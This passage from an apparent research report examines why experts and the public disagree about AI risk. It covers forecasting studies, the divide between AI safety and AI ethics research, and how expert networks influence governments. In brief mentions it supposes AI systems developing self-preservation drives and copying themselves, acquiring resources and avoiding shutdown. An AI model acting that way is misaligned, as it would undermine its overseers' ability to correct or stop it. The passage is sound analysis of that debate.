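A correlation also cannot show that reading caused the worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Careers could also explain the correlation, because safety researchers need to know these terms for their work and chose that work partly out of concern. Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, but their views were different enough to produce much of this weak correlation even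 if knowledge made no difference to anyone else.

About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, including many who did not know the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence". The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Each side knew its own literature better, which is consistent with separate information feeds, but also with ordinary specialisation.

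Field also tried to change people's minds by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people left by that stage, or roughly 22 per reading, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes with one text is also little exposure for someone who has worked in the field for years.

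The audience at the Harvard talk described earlier had more time. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about existential risk raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Before the talk, however, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates. This is evidence against Field's explanation, although the audience was self-selected.

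### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict the future, ran a much more demanding test in April and May 2023. It organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance how to examine their disagreement. The eleven participants who were concerned about AI were all experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a few years. In Pew's surveys, by contrast, the experts were the hopeful side.

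Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

Hardly anyone was persuaded. The concerned group's median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

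The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement was "not due to differences in access to information", because so much new information would otherwise have changed more minds. His conclusion is fair for these 22 people, but FRI had picked them because they disagreed, and most had probably thought about the subject before. The study also could not give the sceptics the experience company staff get from working for months with models that nobody else has seen.

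FRI then looked for the sources of the disagreement. Participants proposed cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and estimated the risk of catastrophe under each possible answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. But participants' estimates implied that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

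Expectations about the next few years therefore explained little of the gap. The groups even agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (the sceptics put the chance at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

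The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and counted a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, which means that many of the "sceptics" doubted the timing more than the danger. FRI changed the period and the outcomes together, so its figures do not show which change mattered more.

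Sceptics based their forecasts on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many logical steps. In Bayesian terms, the groups differed in their priors and in how they interpreted evidence.

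AI has changed a great deal since 2023, mostly in ways the sceptics did not expect. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier FRI tournament. That tournament, in 2022, had shown the same split between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

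Experts and superforecasters no longer look far apart on the timing of advanced AI. In June 2026 FRI published forecasts of when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. But these forecasts came from a different panel than the 2023 ones, and they cover AI's abilities rather than its risks. The 2023 groups also agreed that AI would become very capable this century, yet their estimates of catastrophe did not converge.

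### How much information could explain

Whether information explains the gap depends on which gap is meant. What people have seen could plausibly explain much of the difference in how much AI progress the public and company staff expect, because the two groups rate today's AI alike and draw similar conclusions about jobs from their expectations. Part of the difference probably comes from whom the companies recruit, but nobody has measured how much.

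The collaboration suggests that information explains a much smaller share of the gap on existential risk among well-informed people. Weeks of exchanging evidence and arguments removed a fifth of the gap, and even that may overstate the effect, since the study had no control group and the medians of 22 people can move for other reasons. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from priors about how quickly the world changes and which kinds of argument to trust. The size of the gap also depends on how the risk is defined. The same people gave answers of 20% and 0.12% under one definition and 40% and 30% under another, and only the first pair looks like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

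The influence of values and interests is harder to judge, because these studies mostly asked people what they thought would happen, not what they wanted. Values and interests probably matter most in the disagreement between experts and the public over AI's benefits, since the two groups have different things to gain and lose. They may also have shaped the catastrophe estimates, since some concerned experts have built careers on the risk and superforecasters have reputations for not overreacting to dramatic predictions. FRI asked its participants to state probabilities but didn't ask them to accept a rule that went against their interests.

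## How separate are the AI safety and AI ethics communities?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's arguments in their papers, and they tend to coauthor with people who work on the same subjects. This is some evidence that the two groups have separate news sources, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In one study, about half of the more active authors used the vocabulary of both fields. The best-known public quarrels also involved people who had read the other side's work and rejected it.

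### The dispute in four documents

AI safety and AI ethics both took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems in practice, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AIES and FAccT became the main conferences for ethics researchers.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at FAccT that March, whether language models could be too big. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. They cited an estimate that developing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi. They also argued that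 text collected from the internet over-represents dominant groups and their prejudices, and that hype about language models was drawing effort away from better research.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and it called for audits, watermarks on AI-made content and liability for harm. Its list of supporting research began with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

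Three of that paper's authors objected to the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that it promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter. Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

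Missing information does not explain this exchange well. The institute knew the ethics researchers' paper and thought it supported a pause, and the researchers had read the letter and thought it served the wrong people.

By 2024 the argument had moved on to motives. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presented on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics. Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative.

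Safety researchers have been dismissive too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers had heard their concerns called "pet issues" or mere arguments about status, while safety researchers had heard theirs called a fetish or a religion. In Nguyen's terms, each side was giving its members reasons to distrust the other, which is one mark of an echo chamber. But we can't tell from a collection of complaints how many researchers on either side think this way, and some of the accusations may be fair.

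### Harm now and harm that cannot be undone

Many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Regulators have limited staff, funders have limited money and legislators have limited time. A regulator who spends a year preparing for superintelligence may have nobody left to investigate software that rejects job applicants because of their race. AI companies could welcome a focus on extinction, since rules about hypothetical future systems need not affect the products they sell today. The people who lose out are often already disadvantaged, and they are told to wait while others deal with a danger that may never arrive.

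The argument depends on several causal claims, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. One is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, this would not necessarily have reduced work on present harms.

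The safety side's main reply is that waiting for clear evidence of harm works only if someone can repair the damage afterwards. A bank can correct a biased lending model and compensate at least some of the people it turned down, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

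The strength of this argument depends on how probable the catastrophe is. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of precaution, but a one in a billion chance amounts to only eight. Ethics researchers object that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.

Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues think this disagreement is one of the root differences between the communities. Rapid progress since 2023 has made doubts about AI's abilities a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, but a very capable system is not necessarily uncontrollable.

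The communities also tend to have different values. Safety researchers mostly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

Some work belongs to both communities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, a government that reduces those harms also reduces existential risk. The pause letter also cited this paper.

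### Who writes papers with whom

Public quarrels may involve only a few well-known people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the wider communities are by studying who had written papers together.

They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including AIES, FAccT and the largest machine learning conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

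Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list rather than the ethics list. A paper that scored 1 was pure safety, one that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They gave each author a similar score based on all of that author's papers, then dropped authors with only one paper and linked the remaining 4,564 to their co-authors.

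The researchers report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, a measure called homophily. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers kept the network but assigned the labels at random.

The 83.1% should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, the share of ties that would fall within a group if two groups of equal size mixed freely. The gap is large, but some of it comes from the method, which labels authors using the same papers that create the ties between them. A paper with five authors creates ten ties and pushes all five authors towards the same label, so homophily would be above 50% even if nobody cared which camp their colleagues belonged to. Roytburg and Miller's random comparisons do not remove this effect, because they keep the labels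 and ties but break the connection between them.

The larger problem is that 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. All ties between the camps must therefore involve mixed authors. The published percentages are consistent only with two groups, so the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one camp. A researcher with slightly more safety keywords than ethics keywords would then count as a safety researcher, and a paper by two such researchers would count as evidence of separation.

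The 51% figure may overstate how much the fields mix, because "autonomous systems" is one of the safety keywords. An ethics researcher who used that phrase once could count as a mixed author without having read any safety research.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two communities. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors (about 46 people) were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the top 1% were still on 52.9%. Prolific authors connect all kinds of researchers, so most of this concentration isn't specific to safety and ethics.

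The researchers found that the top 1%'s share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, and they took this as a sign that the links were fragile. The share also fell to zero in both of their randomised comparisons, probably because the 100 people removed included the entire top 1%.

The difference in five-step connections is modest but harder to dismiss. Safety and ethics authors were about a fifth less likely to be connected within five steps than they would be if the labels were random. But even with random labels, nearly 80% of the pairs had no connection that short, so most researchers in this network are far apart whatever they work on. Measuring the same connections between two other specialities, such as computer vision and translation, would show whether safety and ethics are unusually separate.

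Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of where people get their information, because two people can read each other's work every week and never write a paper together. The study left out preprints and blogs too, a serious omission in a field where researchers often publish there first.

### Who discusses whom

Researchers' writing about the other field is better evidence of whether they pay attention to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference covers only AI safety, so the 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints, came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

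The study scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
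|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Compartmentalised coexistence means presenting the two fields' concerns side by side in a paper without discussing where they conflict. Critical bridging means addressing the disagreements and looking for shared work. Radical confrontation means discussing the other field mainly to discredit it.

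Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show that anyone refused. A paper on errors in facial recognition may leave out loss of control because it is irrelevant. We also don't know what share of papers in any other field discuss a neighbouring one.

Citations and mentions are better evidence of whether researchers in each field have heard of the other. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing.

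OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper's title, abstract and full text, and assigned whole-number scores according to written definitions. The two researchers then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers.

The researchers' scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. These later figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because the researchers had seen its reasons.

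The check on disengaged papers was also small, covering only 100. Even if all of them had been classified correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 100 misclassified papers. Only 163 papers fell into the three rarer modes, so that many errors could change their numbers considerably, but would barely affect the finding that most papers do not discuss the other field.

Outright confrontation was more than four times as common in ethics papers (26) as in safety papers (6). These counts are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Some ethics papers argued that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argued that talk of future threats hides present harms.

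This doesn't necessarily mean that ethics researchers are more hostile. AIES and FAccT publish philosophical and social criticism, while much of the safety collection is technical work that gives little occasion for it. Safety researchers may do more of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the study did not cover. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two camps as arguing on Twitter, at conferences, in preprints and through public bets.

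Researchers in the two fields often work on the same problems for different reasons. Both groups want to know how AI systems reach their decisions. An ethics researcher may want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may want to look inside a model to monitor or control its behaviour. Both groups distrust benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, and both study how AI could learn human values. They also worry about malicious use, undisclosed training data and weak governance.

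Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Words about racial disparity, facial recognition and a lack of ways to challenge automated decisions appeared only in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, appeared only in the safety papers.

Papers that seriously discussed the other field mostly did so when writing about values and governance. Moral reasoning was a subject of 31% of critical bridging papers, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. Contact between the fields is therefore mostly on subjects where people can disagree about values, while technical work that might serve both is done separately.

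Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record each paper's position on particular risks and remedies to see what the papers in the three rarer modes disagreed about. It classified 71% of the positions as support, 26% as support with conditions and only 1.4% as opposition. They did not check this coding against independent human judgments, but it suggests that the fields seldom deny each other's specific concerns. One conflict was over open models, which anyone can download and alter. Safety researchers tended to worry about misuse, while ethics researchers worried more about who controls the technology and who can afford it. Restricting open models could ease the worry about misuse but add to the worries about control and affordability.

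### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear more about extinction should care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

Participants were assigned to four groups. The first read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks from AI, the second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely those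 outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm.

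In the second experiment, one result suggested that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Those who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this result and found a small, statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. In every group in the third experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

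The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't displace people's other worries. They did not test the effects of years of coverage, however, and participants could rate both extinction and discrimination as serious, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar point. It finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. Ethics researchers complain mostly about these institutional effects. Safety researchers sometimes dispute that money for one field comes at the other's expense.

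A better test would follow grants, parliamentary hearings and the work of regulators' staff before and after a surge of interest in existential risk. The spring of 2023 is an obvious period to study, but ChatGPT had recently made all kinds of AI a public issue, so spending on both safety and ethics could have risen even if one was taking money from the other. Researchers would therefore need to compare institutions that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not. They would also need to consider each community's access to governments, since the side with better access could win attention without persuading the public.

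### More than two camps

All of these studies divide either researchers or risks into two groups, a division that Bristow and colleagues think is misleading. People who worry about AI also disagree about whether it will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies gain from talk of existential risk, whether open models are dangerous, and how much influence anyone has over the technology's future. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others.

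The usual names add to the confusion. "Near-term" harms such as discrimination are likely to last for decades, and some "long-term" problems of control may cause serious harm within ten years. Calling only one field "ethics" and only the other "safety" is also misleading, because a duty to future generations is an ethical view and a wrongful arrest based on faulty software is a safety matter. *Measuring the Machine* notes that some people treat alignment as a third camp, while others place it within safety or ethics.

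Each field also has internal disagreements that a keyword count would miss. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since 1956. Another critic of the industry might fear AI because it is powerful enough for employers to replace workers with it. Both would count as ethics researchers, but the second might agree with many safety researchers about what AI can do.

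Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into two camps can make the conflict worse. When opinions come in fixed bundles, it is easier to stereotype opponents and harder to find allies who agree with the other side about anything. The large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data suggests that such people may be common among researchers, even if they rarely appear in public arguments.

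The two-camp picture also leaves out accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and oppose most regulation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups. The existential-risk text is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that calls for international action to halt or strictly limit the most advanced AI. The critical-scholarship text is the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, which defends people's right to refuse harmful technology. The accelerationist text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen, which presents technology as the solution to every material problem and regulators as obstacles.

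Three texts cannot represent three movements, since MIRI is more pessimistic than many safety researchers and Andreessen speaks for no organised group. Still, comparing them shows that the division depends on the question. MIRI and DAIR disagree strongly about which harm matters most, but both reject Andreessen's view that a company should be free to build whatever it can.

Critics of the pause letter objected to its priorities and to the people behind it, but according to Bristow and colleagues, the safety and ethics communities support many of the same policies. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. For a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI at all, the gap between safety and ethics researchers may matter less than the gap between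 accelerationists and everyone else, which neither of the two studies of research papers measured.

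## When do expert networks give governments a shared view of a risk?

Expert networks are most likely to give governments a shared view of a risk when leaders are unsure what their interests require, the experts broadly agree, and some of the experts work in government. Leaders are often unsure about AI, but the experts who advise them disagree about which risks matter most. Two international groups of experts now write assessments for all governments, but so far there is little sign that these have brought governments' positions closer.

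### How experts gain influence

Many theories of international politics assume that a state knows its interests and pursues them as far as its power allows. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, asked what happens when a state doesn't know its interests. For example, a finance minister who has never heard of a chemical reaction in the stratosphere has no position on it until someone explains its effects and the cost of stopping it.

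Haas thought that epistemic communities often supply the explanation. Their members can come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how policy could change it;
- standards of evidence, meaning agreed tests for deciding which claims in their field are sound;
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think people will be better off for it.

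A profession may lack a shared policy aim. Most economists, for example, accept similar statistical methods, but some want higher taxes and others want lower ones. Members of a campaign may share an aim but have no agreed way of testing evidence.

The route from expertise to policy runs roughly as follows in Haas's account:

1. Leaders face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and success depends on what other states do. They often need a crisis or shock before they notice how little they understand.
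2. They look for advice. Raw data won't do, and neither will guesses about other governments' intentions. They need someone to interpret a physical or social process for them.
3. Experts who can do this take on responsibilities in ministries and international secretariats, so they can go on giving advice after the crisis has passed.
4. Policy changes, because the experts either tell leaders what their interests are or point out the facts from which leaders work it out. One government then influences others, and the institutions they set up can keep cooperation going even after the balance of power shifts.

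If this is right, separate news sources need not prevent agreement. Ministers in two countries could read entirely different newspapers and still get the same explanation of a problem if their advisers belonged to the same network. They would also share that network's mistakes, as the agents do in Zollman's complete network.

### Ozone

The history of ozone layer protection, one of the cases in the special issue, fits the four steps well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody could see the damage. No government could solve the problem alone, because one country's gases would thin the layer over every other country.

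In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, which gave leaders the kind of shock Haas describes. Experts also had more places in government than before. Haas reports that 118 countries set up environmental and natural resource agencies between 1972 and 1982. NASA and several international bodies sponsored a joint scientific assessment, and American negotiators then proposed phasing out nearly all CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to a complete phase-out.

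According to Haas, experts in the ozone case framed the issue before governments began bargaining and identified specific policies for them to adopt. But companies' interests also favoured a deal. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. A treaty that threatened a larger industry with no replacement product might have failed even if the same scientists had supported it.

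To separate the experts' influence from other causes, the studies in the special issue compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. These comparisons are better evidence than an account of one treaty, but experts don't end up in ministries at random. A government that already wants to protect the environment is more likely to hire environmental scientists.

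### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control is a harder test because the parties were enemies. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that a community of American experts played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control.

One of their central ideas was that a defence against missiles could make both sides less safe. If one side built a shield, the other would fear that its missiles no longer deterred an attack, so it would build more. In a crisis, the side with the shield might also be tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop the few missiles that survived. Both sides would therefore be better off without shields. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was the moral choice. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic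 Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

The network behind this idea was less united than Haas's definition might suggest. Adler describes it as several factions that had common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. It was also national at first, and its ideas spread abroad after the American government took them up.

The American government still had to choose the experts' ideas over others. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to accept them, since the United States was ahead in some of the technology and a race would have been expensive. The experts may have supplied the argument for a bargain that both governments had come to want.

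### Why experts often fail

Governments can choose the experts who suit them. Haas acknowledges the view that leaders accept technical advice only if it serves goals they already have or wins them allies. He replies that in a new and confusing situation, leaders may not know which advice would do that, so they have no basis for choosing. His reply is persuasive for the early years of a problem, but less so once ministries and companies have worked out how each proposed rule would hurt their interests. With AI, many of them have had several years to do so.

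Rival experts can also neutralize each other's influence. Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. For example, a minister might receive one report recommending licences for the most powerful AI models and another recommending audits of the software that decides welfare claims. She could choose the cheaper policy, or neither, and truthfully say that the experts disagree about priorities.

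Power also limits the influence of expert networks. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political fights. Haas also cites studies of American science policy that found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived at best.

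Research on expert networks may make experts look more powerful than they are. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most studies had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A researcher who picks a successful treaty and looks for influential experts will nearly always find some, because governments seldom negotiate a technical treaty without them. Cases where governments ignored clear advice from a united group of experts are more informative.

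### AI safety and AI ethics as epistemic communities

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety is an epistemic community. They examined four ways its members produce and spread ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company on a careers adviser's suggestion, and keep reading the forums. Wealthy donors paid for much of the community's growth. In 2022 a fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave grants to many organisations in the field. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

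In the thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) studies the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish finds that the AI safety community had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to achieve lasting influence in either country, and attributes this failure to great power competition. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed. In China, the state endorsed principles of AI ethics and gave experts roles in its institutions, but it prioritized ideological conformity and national security in its policy.

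The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Ahmed and colleagues show how the community recruits, pays and informs its members, and they infer influence from the number of members who now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. That is evidence for Haas's third step, access. Kalish asks about the fourth step, changed policy, which experts can fail to achieve even when they work inside a ministry.

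Ahmed and colleagues also use a looser definition than Haas, requiring shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge but not a common policy aim. AI safety researchers have no common aim, since some want to halt the most advanced AI while others build it at companies and want better tests. If Haas is right that a common aim matters, this division could explain part of the failure that Kalish attributes to rivalry between states.

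Arms control also suggests that rivalry isn't a complete explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile in 1972 as the United States and China are now, and they still adopted the experts' idea. But each could count the other's missile sites by satellite, and neither expected to profit from missile defence. AI offers governments commercial as well as military gains, and a training run is harder to detect by satellite than a radar station. Kalish's thesis covers only the two main rivals, so it can't show whether the same experts did better where rivalry was weaker. The European Union, which has passed binding rules on advanced models, would be a useful comparison.

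AI ethics fits Haas's definition about as well as AI safety does. Its researchers share a concern for people who are already badly off, and they broadly agree that harm comes from decisions about how to design and use AI. They agree less about evidence. Some measure error rates across racial groups, while others rely on interviews, history or philosophy. They also differ on policy, since those who want audits of facial recognition expect the police to keep using it, while those who defend the right to refuse the technology do not.

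AI ethics may have had more success in shaping the language of official documents. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, traces international debate on AI governance back to ethical principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability. UNESCO and other international organisations still use these principles, but most governments decide for themselves whether to put them into practice, so the language has spread more widely than the policies.

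Neither safety researchers nor ethics researchers are a typical expert network, and the two groups seldom write papers together. The factions Adler described suggest that they could still give governments a shared view. Safety and ethics researchers rarely deny each other's specific concerns, and a coalition that agreed on a few measures, such as incident reporting, could give governments one recommendation instead of two.

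### Two attempts at a shared assessment

The first attempt began at Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present commissioned a series of scientific reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, including its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

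According to the abstract by Bengio et al., the nominees gave only technical feedback, and the experts had full discretion over the content. A government could therefore object to a sentence but not veto it. The report endorses no policy, so experts who agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy can both sign it.

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly agreed by consensus to create it in August 2025, but the vote to appoint its members in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. This partly supports Kalish, because the country with the most advanced AI companies opposed the panel. China's vote is weak evidence against Kalish, because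 supporting a panel that can't make rules commits a government to very little.

The Secretary-General chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants, and no country could have more than two members, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and don't submit their findings to the UN for approval. They elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa to lead them.

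Governments disagreed about this independence. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that those countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed it. Scientists lose credibility if governments edit their work, but governments may ignore a report they had no part in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, gives governments a much larger role and takes far longer to produce its reports.

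| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
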